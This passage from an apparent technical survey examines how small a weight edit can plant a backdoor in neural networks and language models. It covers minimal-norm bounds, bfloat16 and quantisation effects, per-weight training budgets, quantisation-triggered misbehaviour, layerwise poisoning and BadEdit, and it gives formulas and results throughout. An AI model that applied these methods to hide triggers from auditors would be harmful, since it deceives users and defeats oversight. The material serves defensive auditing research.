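| One layer, clean behaviour preserved | 0.00028 | 1.40% | 1.15 |
| 16 layers | 0.0000076 | 0.04% | 0.13 |
| 16 layers, clean behaviour preserved | 0.000018 | 0.09% | 0.29 |

The 16-layer edits change each matrix by at most about 0.1%, the size of change that Khilar and Verma measured for short benign fine-tunes. On this estimate, an auditor who accepts every change in the normal range would also accept the backdoor.

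The estimate assumes that the contributions add up and that nothing nonlinear happens between the edited layers. In a real model, each later layer receives a residual stream that the earlier edits have already changed, and it may amplify the shift or partly cancel it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that in a Llama model a layer's contribution sometimes partly opposes that of the previous layer, mostly with cosines between −0.15 and −0.25. An attacker would need a larger edit to overcome such a correction. The argument also requires the trigger to be recognisable in the input of every edited layer. In early layers, the vector at the position where the behaviour must appear may not yet contain information about the trigger.

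### Rounding as a practical floor

Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant bits of each weight. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the spacing between neighbouring values near a weight w as

2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For weights between 0.016 and 0.031, this is the step of 0.00012 used above. If the base weight is already a bfloat16 value, rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than half a step.

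The single-layer edit moves a typical weight by a full step, so most of the edit survives rounding. The 16-layer edit moves each weight by only a sixteenth of that step, so it registers only in weights smaller than roughly 0.002 to 0.004, where the steps are finer. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, between 84% and 92% of them are too large to change. According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a change of 0.00001 can't alter any bfloat16 weight above about 0.004. In SmolVLA, a model that controls robots, a similar share of the weights in the module that produces actions, 88%, are above that size. In the 16-layer example, plain rounding would leave only about 15% of the intended shift.

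The same shift can survive if fewer weights move further. If one weight in sixteen moves by a full step, the combined effect on the output is the same on average, but the norm of the change in each matrix is four times as large. Stochastic rounding, one of the techniques that *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) uses to preserve small training updates, produces this kind of change. It rounds each value up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct.

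Across 16 layers, the total norm of such an edit is 0.5, the same as for the single-layer edit, so rounding has cancelled the √L reduction. But each matrix changes by only 0.15%, compared with 0.61% for the single-layer edit, so spreading still makes the edit harder to detect with a check that measures one matrix at a time.

Edits below this floor can still survive. Weights much smaller than 0.02 have finer steps, so they can keep changes that rounding would erase in larger weights. A checkpoint published in 32-bit format has steps 65,536 times finer than bfloat16, so it can hold the full 16-layer edit.

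An update can also keep its effect after losing many of its weight changes. Shiromani repeated the preference training of OLMo 2 1B twice, which moved the weights by about 0.085% of their norm. Rounding the results to bfloat16 left about 48% of the weights identical to the starting checkpoint, but the effect per unit of weight change shifted by only 3%. The changes that remained after rounding produced nearly all of the effect. So a large share of unchanged weights is weak evidence that nothing important has happened.

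Converting a model to a coarser format can even enlarge a change. *Draw Once* (2026) examined nine released checkpoints and found that about 6.2% of the matrix weights lay exactly halfway between two values of a common 8-bit format. A tiny change to one of these weights can make it round to the other value. The 8-bit step is 16 times as large as the bfloat16 step, so a one-step change in the published file can become 16 times as large in the converted model.

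### A general theory of minimal weight changes

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extend the single-layer calculation to several inputs and connect it to the network's final output. Stack the vectors that enter the layer as the columns of a matrix R, and the required shifts in the layer's output as the columns of a matrix D. The smallest edit that produces those shifts is

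ΔW = D R†

where R† is the pseudoinverse of R, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. With one input, R† is xᵀ/‖x‖² and the formula reduces to the one derived above. Clean inputs get columns of zeros in D. With one clean input at a cosine of 0.9, the formula gives the same factor of 2.3. More generally, the edit becomes large when the network has to treat nearly identical inputs differently. Its rank, the number of independent directions it uses, is at most the number of inputs whose output it changes.

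Evans and Tanner find D by starting from the final scores that the attacker wants and running the later layers backwards. This works only if those layers are locally invertible, meaning that a small change in the final scores can be traced back to a change at the edited layer. Their formula covers only one edited layer. For several layers, they prove a weaker result: allowing more layers to change never increases the smallest total norm, since the attacker can always leave the additional layers unchanged.

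Their second main result is a lower bound that applies to any architecture and any number of edited layers. It uses the margin γ, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the next highest score. It also uses a Lipschitz constant L_θ, the largest amount by which the scores can move per unit of weight change. To change the model's answer on a given input, a weight change must satisfy

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ / (√2 L_θ)

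The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers one score by γ/2 and raises the other by γ/2. Together, these changes have length γ/√2.

The first tests used very small networks. In a five-layer network that sorted points in a plane into four classes, the exact formula gave minimum norms between 0.104 and 0.421, depending on the layer. Evans and Tanner then trained one layer at a time to misclassify a chosen point while keeping the change small. Every successful change was larger than the calculated minimum, ranging from 6% larger to nearly four times as large. Training can therefore come close to the minimum without reaching it, and Tanveer notes that gradient-guided edits to language models do not guarantee a change of minimum size either.

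In tests on a ten-layer network with 32 neurons per layer, the total norm of the edit fell as more layers were allowed to change, as the theory predicts. No edit was smaller than the lower bound.

### Compression thresholds

Evans and Tanner apply the bound to backdoors that stay dormant until a user compresses the published model. Because compression changes the weights, the bound gives an amount of compression below which the backdoor can't become active on a particular input.

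This was tested on one image with ResNet18, an image classifier. The margin was 2.55 and the estimated Lipschitz constant about 564, so the weights had to move by at least 0.0032 to change the answer. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, moved them by only 0.0020 when it removed 10% of the weights, so the backdoor could not become active at that level. At higher levels the bound no longer ruled out a change, but the answer did not flip until pruning reached 17%, when the weights had moved by 0.0914, almost 29 times the minimum. Part of this gap is expected because pruning doesn't specifically move the weights in the most damaging direction.

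The attacks worked well on image classifiers and on RoBERTa, an older language model with about 125 million parameters. Removing 5% of RoBERTa's weights raised the attack success rate from 1% to 99.7% and left clean accuracy at 76.3%. The attack was much less stealthy on the larger Phi-2. It already succeeded on 32% of triggered questions before pruning. Removing 20% of the weights raised this to over 99% but cut clean accuracy from 90% to 64.5%.

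### How far the theory applies to language models

The exact formula does not strictly hold for modern language models, because their later layers are not invertible in the required way. For Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact inverse with a linear approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The approximation suggested that later layers are more sensitive than earlier ones. They also used it to estimate how far they could reduce the rank of Phi-2's matrices from 2,560, to compress the model, without changing its output on their test samples. The approximation gave a rank of about 1,900, and the more cautious Lipschitz bound gave about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a way to measure sensitivity, not a formal certificate. The Lipschitz constants for large networks are also local estimates, so a threshold based on them is only as reliable as those estimates.

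A backdoor in a language model usually has to work for many sentences that contain the trigger, and often has to produce a whole sequence of tokens. One small edit can work for all the triggered inputs if they share a strong common direction. Otherwise, D has more independent columns and the edit must be larger. The attacker's chosen token may also start far below the model's second choice, in which case the shift has to be greater than the margin between the model's top two choices.

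The bound applies to one input at a time, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the margin on a triggered input. The auditor could rule out any change of output without knowing the trigger by basing the threshold on the smallest margin over all possible inputs. But language models often give their top two tokens almost equal probability, so this threshold would be close to zero, and practically every benign fine-tune would exceed it.

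## Backdoor training under a limit on how far each weight may move

Garg and colleagues tested whether an attacker can find a small backdoor edit in practice, which a formula for the smallest possible edit does not show. They used training to add backdoors to existing classifiers while keeping every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. Later researchers applied similar limits, or penalties on the distance from the base model, to language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

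### The training problem

The attacker starts with a trained classifier M and wants a new one, M′, that agrees with M unless the input contains the trigger T, in which case it should give the attacker's chosen answer, y. For every training example, the attacker adds a copy that contains the trigger and has the label y. Training then minimises this loss, summed over the training set:

loss = CE(M′(x + T), y) + λ · CE(M′(x), M(x))

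CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the desired answer. The first term covers triggered inputs and the second covers clean ones. The factor λ sets how much agreement with the original model matters compared with the backdoor. In one test, raising λ improved clean accuracy and weakened the backdoor.

The clean part compares M′'s answers with those of the original model M, not with the correct ones. An ideal M′ would therefore repeat M's mistakes, and no test on clean inputs could distinguish it from M.

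Garg and colleagues assume that the attacker has the original training data, which is rarely true for a large language model. They note that earlier work had planted backdoors with substitute data, but without limiting how far each weight could move.

### What the projection does

After each training step, the attacker moves any weight that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted value. If w₀ is the original weight and ε is the budget, the rule is

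w ← min(max(w, w₀ − ε), w₀ + ε)

With a budget of 0.01, a weight that started at 0.300 can end up anywhere from 0.290 to 0.310. If a training step takes it to 0.314, the projection sets it to 0.310. Later steps can move it back towards the middle. Together, the permitted values of all the weights form a box around the original model, which is why this is a limit on the largest-entry norm of the weight change.

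The budget is the same for large and small weights. Under a budget of 0.01, a weight of 3 can change by only a third of a percent, while a weight of 0.003 can more than quadruple or change sign.

### How well the box matches rounding error

Garg and colleagues chose this limit partly because rounding also moves each weight by a small amount. They argue that rounding errors from transferring a model to different hardware or software could conceal a backdoor. Their example is a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸, which changes by about 33% when a device stores it at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision. That change is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than a limit of 0.01.

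The comparison works poorly for floating-point formats such as bfloat16, whose rounding errors grow with the size of the weight. The largest weight in one of the text classifiers was about 3.1, and rounding to bfloat16 moves a weight of that size by at most 0.008. It moves a weight near 0.02 by at most 0.00006. A change of 0.01 to either weight is too large to be a rounding error.

Integer formats are a better match because their steps are equally wide for all the weights that share a scale. If a weight of 3.1 sets the scale of an 8-bit format, the steps are about 0.024 wide, and rounding can move any of those weights by up to 0.012. Changes of up to 0.01 per weight could therefore pass for 8-bit quantisation error in that model. An auditor who compares two unquantised files doesn't need to allow for this error.

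### Results on text classifiers

The text experiments used a convolutional network (CNN), which scans a sentence three, four or five words at a time, and an LSTM, which processes the words in order. Both were small, with roughly 360,000 and 540,000 weights respectively, not counting the vectors that represent words. The trigger was the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every such sentence as positive.

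The table gives the results on movie reviews. The ℓ2 change is the relative Frobenius norm for the whole model.

| Budget ε | CNN clean accuracy | CNN attack success | CNN ℓ2 change | LSTM clean accuracy | LSTM attack success | LSTM ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.0% | – | – | 80.8% | – | – |
| 0.001 | 79.6% | 52.1% | 0.07% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 0.29% |
| 0.005 | 72.8% | 72.1% | 0.30% | 76.3% | 78.1% | 1.42% |
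| 0.01 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 0.54% | 77.6% | 99.2% | 2.34% |
| 0.1 | 78.9% | 100% | 0.65% | 79.8% | 100% | 3.64% |
| No limit | 79.8% | 100% | 0.67% | 80.4% | 100% | 3.99% |

An attack success rate of 52% is close to chance. The rate covers all triggered reviews, including those that were already positive, so a model that ignores the trigger scores about 50%. The CNN's 72% at a budget of 0.005 therefore means the trigger changed the answer for fewer than half of the negative reviews.

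For the CNN, the limit did little to reduce the overall size of the change. A limit of 0.01 cut the largest change to any weight from 1.92% to 0.32% of the largest weight, but the ℓ2 change fell only from 0.67% to 0.54%, and clean accuracy was four points lower than without a limit. The limit would barely help an attacker evade an auditor who measures the Frobenius norm. For the LSTM, the same limit reduced the ℓ2 change by about 40% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points.

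The other two tasks were to decide whether a sentence is subjective and whether an opinion is positive. On these tasks, the limit reduced the ℓ2 change by a quarter to two fifths. Without a limit, attack success was 100% in every case.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Clean accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Attack success, ε = 0.01 | ℓ2 change, ε = 0.01 | Clean accuracy, no limit | ℓ2 change, no limit |
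|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, subjectivity | 88.0% | 88.5% | 100% | 0.47% | 90.0% | 0.77% |
| CNN, opinion | 88.2% | 86.6% | 100% | 0.47% | 89.6% | 0.79% |
| LSTM, subjectivity | 86.1% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 2.32% | 89.2% | 3.42% |
| LSTM, opinion | 88.8% | 86.5% | 100% | 2.40% | 89.7% | 3.25% |

A tighter limit on each weight can make the overall change larger, because training then has to move more weights. When Garg and colleagues cut the LSTM's limit from 0.1 to 0.01, the ℓ2 change rose from 2.26% to 2.32% on the subjectivity task and from 2.18% to 2.40% on the opinion task. The sum of the absolute changes rose more, from 2.27% to 2.87% of the weights' own sum on the subjectivity task and from 2.05% to 2.95% on the opinion task.

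Clean accuracy on movie reviews was lowest when each weight could move by at most 0.005, and it recovered as the limit loosened. Garg and colleagues suggest that a tight limit lets the model learn the backdoor but not keep its original behaviour as well. If so, an attacker who keeps every weight change very small risks a drop in accuracy that ordinary testing would reveal.

However, high accuracy does not show that a model is free of backdoors. On the subjectivity task, the models backdoored without a limit on weight changes were two to three points more accurate than the originals. One possible reason is that the poisoned training set contained extra examples of the positive class.

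### Deeper networks need a smaller budget

Garg and colleagues also attacked image classifiers with 20, 32 and 56 layers. The trigger was a blank square in one corner of the image, meant to make the classifier answer "dog". When each weight could move by at most 0.002, the attack success rate was 18% for the 20-layer network, 37% for the 32-layer one and 75% for the 56-layer one. With a limit of 0.005, it was at least 90% for all three.

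This fits the calculation for edits spread over several layers, in which each layer has to contribute less when there are more layers. It also suggests that per-weight limits taken from these small networks are too loose for a modern language model, which has far more weights to move.

The limit helped the attacker more here than on movie reviews. In the 56-layer network, a limit of 0.005 per weight reduced the ℓ2 change from 13.0% to 5.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point.

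### Why training without a limit also stays close

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, found that backdoor training stays close to the original weights even without a limit, as long as it starts from the clean model. They trained backdoors into a 34-layer image classifier in several ways. In every row of this table except the last, training started from the clean model and used only 640 images.

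| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | ℓ2 norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned training | 93.6% | 97.6% | 1.51 |
| With a penalty on ℓ2 distance | 93.7% | 93.5% | 0.88 |
| With logit anchoring | 94.4% | 97.3% | 1.33 |
| All the data, random starting weights | 94.7% | 99.6% | 44.1 |

The model trained from random weights was about 29 times as far from the clean model as the model trained from the clean weights. The distance penalty reduced the change by about another 40% and lowered attack success by four points.

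Zhang and colleagues explain this by looking at the loss near the clean model. Training has already minimised the loss on clean data, and the backdoor adds a new demand only for triggered inputs. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes how steeply that loss rises in each direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, and η the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. For small changes, the new minimum is at a distance

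δ ≈ −η H⁻¹ g

from the clean weights. If the loss on poisoned examples must fall by ΔL for the backdoor to work, there is a suitable change with a norm of at most about

ΔL / (‖g‖ · cos(g, H⁻¹g))

The edit size given by Zhang and colleagues' formula is small if the gradient is large and points in a direction in which the clean loss hardly rises. They expect this when the trigger uses a feature that varies little in normal data, such as a rare word or a blank corner of an image. The formula complements the lower bound that Evans and Tanner proved by giving a size at which some edit works, to the extent that the approximation holds.

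Training also tends to find a nearby solution first. According to results that Zhang and colleagues cite, the number of steps needed to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance, and training takes a long time to leave a good solution. An attacker who fine-tunes the published model therefore gets a fairly small weight difference without trying to.

### Logit anchoring

A backdoored model can have the same clean accuracy as the original and still get different questions wrong. Zhang and colleagues wanted the two models to agree on each individual input. Their method, logit anchoring, penalises changes in the model's logits, which are the scores it computes before converting them to probabilities. For a clean input x, the penalty is

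Σᵢ (sᵢ′(x) − sᵢ(x))²

where sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the original and new scores for answer i. For small changes, half of this sum is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

In the image classifier, anchoring cut the average squared change in the scores on clean images from 1.39 to 0.36, but it did not reliably reduce the weight change. When the attacker had all the training data, the norm of the weight change was slightly larger with anchoring (2.23) than with ordinary backdoor training (2.11).

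The same methods worked on BERT, an early Google language model with about 110 million parameters. The attacker had 64 sentences, and the trigger was the word "cf". On long film reviews, attack success was above 99% with every method, but ordinary poisoned training reduced clean accuracy from 93.6% to 78.9%. Clean accuracy was 80.3% with a penalty on ℓ2 distance, 83.0% with a variant that penalises movement most in the weights that matter most for clean inputs, and 84.9% with anchoring. On shorter reviews, it fell from 92.3% to 87.6% with ordinary training, 88.3% with the distance penalty and 88.5% with anchoring. An attacker with this little data would probably reduce accuracy enough that the owner could notice.

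Zhang and colleagues also found that backdoors were harder to detect and remove when the model's weights stayed close to the clean ones. One detector feeds a model random noise and counts how often the model gives a very confident answer. It easily caught the backdoored image classifier trained from random weights but missed the ones trained from the clean model. Further training on 2,000 clean images removed the backdoor completely from the model trained from random weights, only partly from the ordinary fine-tuned one, and not at all from the anchored one.

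This detector failed, but it does not use the base model, so a comparison with the base model's weights might still work. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that attacks designed to be hard to notice in a model's inputs and internal features could still be identified from its weights.

### Rounding intervals as a box

Attacks on quantised models show how much behaviour can change under a much tighter limit on weight movement. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of values, so all weights within a certain interval round to the same value. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains that an attacker can move weights within these intervals, changing the full-precision model without changing its quantised version. The intervals limit how far each weight may move, as in the work of Garg and colleagues, but here the limit varies from weight to weight.

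Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization*, used such a limit to mark models so that their owners could recognise them. They trained a model to output a fixed message in full precision while its 8-bit version stayed the same. Each weight could move by at most 0.4 of an 8-bit step, or about 0.3% of the largest weight in its row. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, produced the message on 100% of test inputs, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produced it on 81%. The 8-bit versions still gave their normal answers every time. This is direct evidence that small changes to each weight can give an existing language model a completely different behaviour.

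Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, limited how far each weight could move while removing bad behaviour rather than while adding it. They first trained a model to misbehave and worked out the interval in which each weight could move without changing its quantised value. They then trained the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model, using projection to keep each weight inside its interval. The published model behaves well, but the misbehaviour returns when a user quantises it, without needing a trigger in the input.

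*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a file format many people use to run models on their own computers. GGUF's common quantisation methods choose each block's scale by optimisation, so the exact intervals are hard to calculate. The attack instead keeps most weights between their original value and the value they round to. In this table, the 8-bit results come from the 2024 paper and the GGUF results from the 2025 one.

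| Model | Measure | Full precision | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B | Code without known vulnerabilities | 82.6% | 2.8% (8-bit) |
| Phi-2 | Code without known vulnerabilities | 98.0% | 18.5% (8-bit) |
| Gemma 2B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.13% | 74.5% (8-bit) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code without known vulnerabilities | 99.9% | 20.0% (4-bit GGUF) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% (4-bit GGUF) |

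The boxes were very narrow. In Qwen2.5-3B, the exact intervals averaged 0.00068 wide for an 8-bit format and 0.0070 for a 4-bit one. The GGUF method's approximate intervals, also tried on these two formats, were three to four times narrower. At an average width of 0.00021, training could still turn a model that wrote insecure code into one that wrote secure code 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the original model. A budget of 0.01 in the experiments by Garg and colleagues gives a box 0.02 wide, almost a hundred times as wide. The larger models have thousands of times as many weights, so each weight needs to contribute much less.

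Wider intervals make the attack easier. Phi-2's intervals were almost twice as wide as StarCoder 1B's, because Phi-2 has more large weights and the largest weight in a block sets the scale. The gap in code security between the full-precision and quantised versions reached 80 points for Phi-2, compared with 56 for StarCoder 1B.

Adding random noise to a model's weights before quantising them can undo the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the code security of the 8-bit version of Phi-2 from 18.5% to 97.5%, with little effect on its other scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, noise of 0.0001 was enough to restore the original level. This probably works because the noise has the same effect as stochastic rounding, so the quantised model matches the full-precision one on average. Too much noise damages the model, however, and at 0.01 Phi-2's score on a programming test fell from 48.7%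 to 9.8%.

In both papers by Egashira and colleagues, the box surrounds the model that had already learned to misbehave, and nothing limits how far that model has moved from the original. The results therefore do not show how far a malicious checkpoint would be from its base. An auditor who subtracts the base model's weights from the checkpoint's would measure the change from both stages of training together. These results are a reason to test a model in the format in which it will run, as well as the format in which it arrived.

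*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the projection but uses a different objective to add and remove the harmful behaviour. *AGENTQ* (2026) applies the attack to agents that use tools. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider who posts a model on a public hub does not know which quantisation method its users will choose, and so can only target the common ones.

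### Tests on models with more than a billion parameters

Researchers have published few tests on large language models of the original problem, in which a trigger in the input activates the backdoor and the limit applies to the distance from a clean base. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, where they attacked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They let every weight change and penalized ℓ2 distance instead of limiting how far each weight could move.

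The backdoor training was meant to test a system for auditing cloud companies that fine-tune models for clients. The system repeats selected parts of the training on trusted hardware and compares the results. The two calculations never match exactly, because different chips round differently, so the auditor must tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest company might try to hide a backdoor within that tolerance.

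Jin and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could fit within a limit on how far each weight may move by searching for the smallest weight change that made a model give the attacker's answer on a triggered input while preserving its behaviour on clean ones. Every successful change was orders of magnitude larger than the discrepancies from repeating the training in bfloat16. They designed each attack for a single example and argue that a practical backdoor, which must work on many inputs, would need a larger change.

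They call their figures a lower bound, but gradient training can miss the smallest change, as it did in Evans and Tanner's small networks. A better search might therefore find smaller edits for the same example, but it would have to be far better to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The result is reassuring for a client who can have the supplier's training repeated step by step. Someone who has only the base model and the finished checkpoint must allow for all the changes from fine-tuning, which are usually far larger than rounding discrepancies. Jin and colleagues did not compare their attacks with changes of that size.

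## Edits spread across layers and modules

A tight limit on how much each weight can change makes backdoor training change more weights, but most spread-out backdoors arise without such a limit, because of the method the attacker uses. Poisoned training changes nearly every weight, a LoRA fine-tune changes every matrix that has an adapter, and some direct edits divide one change among several chosen layers.

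### Three ways a change becomes spread out

In ordinary poisoned training, the attacker mixes triggered examples with clean ones and trains all the weights, without controlling which weights hold the backdoor. The weight difference covers the whole checkpoint, and the part that produces the backdoor is mixed with what the model learned from the clean examples.

LoRA changes only the matrices that receive an adapter, but attackers and honest developers often attach one to every attention and feed-forward matrix. Tanveer compared two LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one benign and one with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase. The backdoored model differed from the base in 196 matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, and these matrices hold 87.7% of its parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the embedding matrix. The benign fine-tune changed the same 196 matrices, so a list of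 changed matrices could not distinguish the two. Tanveer's test for outlying changes flagged both models.

In a closed-form edit, the attacker calculates the weight change with linear algebra instead of training the weights. The attacker must choose which matrices to edit, usually the output matrices of a few feed-forward modules. The change is dense within each chosen matrix and zero in all other weights.

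### Poisoning the early layers to survive fine-tuning

Some attackers want their backdoor to survive further training by the victim. Around 2020, people usually downloaded a model such as BERT and fine-tuned it on a classification task. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, created backdoors that could survive this fine-tuning with success rates of up to 100%, even when the attacker did not know the victim's data or settings. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate could remove them.

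Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, explained why clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor. Poisoned training normally calculates its loss from the last layer's output and changes the upper layers most. Clean fine-tuning does the same, so it overwrites the layers that contain the backdoor.

Their solution was to train every layer against the trigger. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text, and a classifier reads that token's vector after the last of its 12 layers. Li, Song and colleagues applied one shared classifier, F, to the token's vector after every layer and added up the losses:

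loss = Σᵢ [ CE(F(ĥᵢ), target label) + CE(F(hᵢ), correct label) ]

Here hᵢ is the vector after layer i for a clean text, and ĥᵢ is the vector for the same text with the trigger. To reduce this loss, training has to make even the first layers respond to the trigger.

The next table shows how well the backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, measured as the share of triggered texts from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 5 times the learning rate used for poisoning on the film reviews and 2.5 times on the spam data.

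| Victim's data | Attacker's data | No backdoor | Ordinary poisoning | Kurita and colleagues' method | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | Short reviews | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| Short reviews | Long reviews | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| Long reviews | Long reviews | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| Long reviews | Short reviews | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
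| Lingspam emails | Lingspam emails | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Lingspam emails | Enron emails | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Enron emails | Enron emails | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Enron emails | Lingspam emails | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Layerwise poisoning usually lasted better than the other two methods, though in one case it had no advantage and in another no method worked. Its advantage came from resisting vigorous fine-tuning; when the victim used the same learning rate as the attacker, all three methods were effective on short reviews. On both short and long reviews, layerwise poisoning lowered clean accuracy by two to five percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model. One trigger word was often not enough in long reviews, which averaged 230 words. Inserting ten copies instead of one raised the success rate in the fourth row from 15.0% to 55.7%.

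Li, Song and colleagues also trained a version that responds to a pair of meaningless words, such as "cf bb", but not to either word alone. It worked slightly less well on reviews and better on spam. A defender who tests each word in the vocabulary separately would miss it.

After fine-tuning, they classified texts from each layer's vector to check where the backdoor was. The trigger still changed the answer in the early layers, and its effect had weakened only in the top few. They also compared a sentence containing the trigger with the same sentence containing a different meaningless word. In the early layers, the two sentences had nearly the same classification token vectors in both a clean model and one poisoned by the method of Kurita and colleagues, but different vectors in the layerwise model.

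These measurements describe the model's activations, the numbers it computes from an input. Li, Song and colleagues did not publish the norm of the weight change for any layer. Their explanation suggests that layerwise poisoning could be easier to notice by comparing weights, because it changes early layers that clean fine-tuning of BERT mostly leaves unchanged. Changes in early layers would be a weaker clue in newer models, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed weights in nearly every matrix.

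### BadEdit treats a backdoor as an association

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor by adapting a method for correcting facts in a model. The method treats a feed-forward module as a memory that stores associations. The key, k, is the activations of the module's hidden neurons at one position in the text. The output matrix W turns the key into the value, v = Wk, which the module adds to the residual stream. In a sentence about the CEO of Apple, for example, the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value helps the model produce "Tim Cook". Changing W changes the value that the module returns for a given key.

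For a backdoor, the key comes from the trigger's position, and the new value leads the model to give the attacker's answer. A single key is not enough, because the activations at the trigger also depend on the surrounding words. Li, Li and colleagues therefore put the trigger, the meaningless word "tq", into 15 example texts and took a key from each. For each key, they used gradient descent to find a value that made the attacker's answer likely. This step changes only the value vector, not the weights.

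They then looked for a weight change that gives the trigger keys their new values without disturbing other associations. If the columns of K_b and V_b are the trigger keys and their new values, and the columns of K and V are keys and values from ordinary text, the aim is to minimise

‖(W + ΔW)K − V‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K_b − V_b‖²

The first term is the preservation term. The original matrix already satisfies WK = V, so this term equals ‖ΔW K‖², the total squared change in the module's output on ordinary text. The second term measures how far the trigger keys are from producing their new values. If R = V_b − WK_b is the shift that the trigger keys still need, the best solution is

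ΔW = R K_bᵀ (C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹, where C = KKᵀ

Li, Li and colleagues used an existing estimate of C, computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They also added a correction of the same form for clean versions of the example texts.

For a single key k, the smallest possible edit has rows that point along k, whereas the rows of this edit point along C⁻¹k. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that ordinary text uses heavily and more to those it rarely uses, so the edit responds mostly to what is unusual about the trigger. The edit is also a compromise, since the trigger keys do not get the full shift and the output on ordinary text still changes slightly.

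### Dividing the edit among layers

BadEdit changes three consecutive layers in its main experiments. The rule for sharing the work comes from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, who used it to insert many facts at once. The editor calculates the required shift at the last chosen layer, L, and then edits the layers from the lowest upwards. At layer l, the edit aims to supply this fraction of the shift that is still missing:

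1 / (L − l + 1)

If the chosen layers are 5, 6 and 7, layer 5 is assigned a third of the shift, layer 6 half of what remains, and layer 7 the rest. If every edit worked perfectly, each layer would contribute a third. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) derives this equal split but notes that the errors ignored in the derivation often leave the final result short of the target. In the ideal case, with keys of equal length, the √L argument implies that editing three layers requires a total norm about 1.7 times smaller than editing one.

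The rule also gives every layer's contribution the same direction. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that only the size of the requested shift depends on the layer. The best direction can differ between layers, so sharing a change in this way can weaken it. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) compared these shared shifts with shifts calculated separately for each layer, and found that the two became less alike the further a layer was from the last one. When the researchers edited one layer at a time, the separately calculated shifts were more than three times as effective on average.

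### How well BadEdit works

The main tests used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The attacker aimed to make the models label reviews as negative, label news stories as sport, state that a person's mother tongue was Hungarian, and express a negative opinion of any topic. Without examples in the prompt, the attack success rate was at least 96.4% on every task in both models. The rate was between 91.6% and 100% on Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, where the edit covered only two layers.

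The edit hardly changed GPT-2 XL's behaviour on clean inputs. The model classified 57.8% of clean reviews correctly both before and after the edit, though this is a weak test because guessing would give about 50%. With a few examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 86.1% both before and after. On an unrelated question-answering test, it scored 44.5% before the edit and 44.3% after. Ordinary poisoned training on 67,349 reviews planted an almost equally reliable backdoor but reduced the model's question-answering score to 31.6%.

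The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on the full clean training sets. Its success rate stayed above 99.9% in GPT-2 XL, but in GPT-J it fell to 89% on reviews and 85% on news. Changing the label in the prompt from "Negative" to "Bad" had a larger effect, lowering the success rate on reviews to 61% in GPT-2 XL and 58% in GPT-J.

Li, Li and colleagues then tried the edit at different layers of GPT-2 XL. It worked worst in the first 10 layers and the last 5, while layers 15 to 35 gave success rates close to 100%. Clean accuracy barely changed wherever they placed it. Early layers may not yet have combined the trigger with its context, and an edit near the end leaves few layers to turn the shift into a different answer. Because the edit works across so many middle layers, auditors can't rely on checking only the layers named in a published attack.

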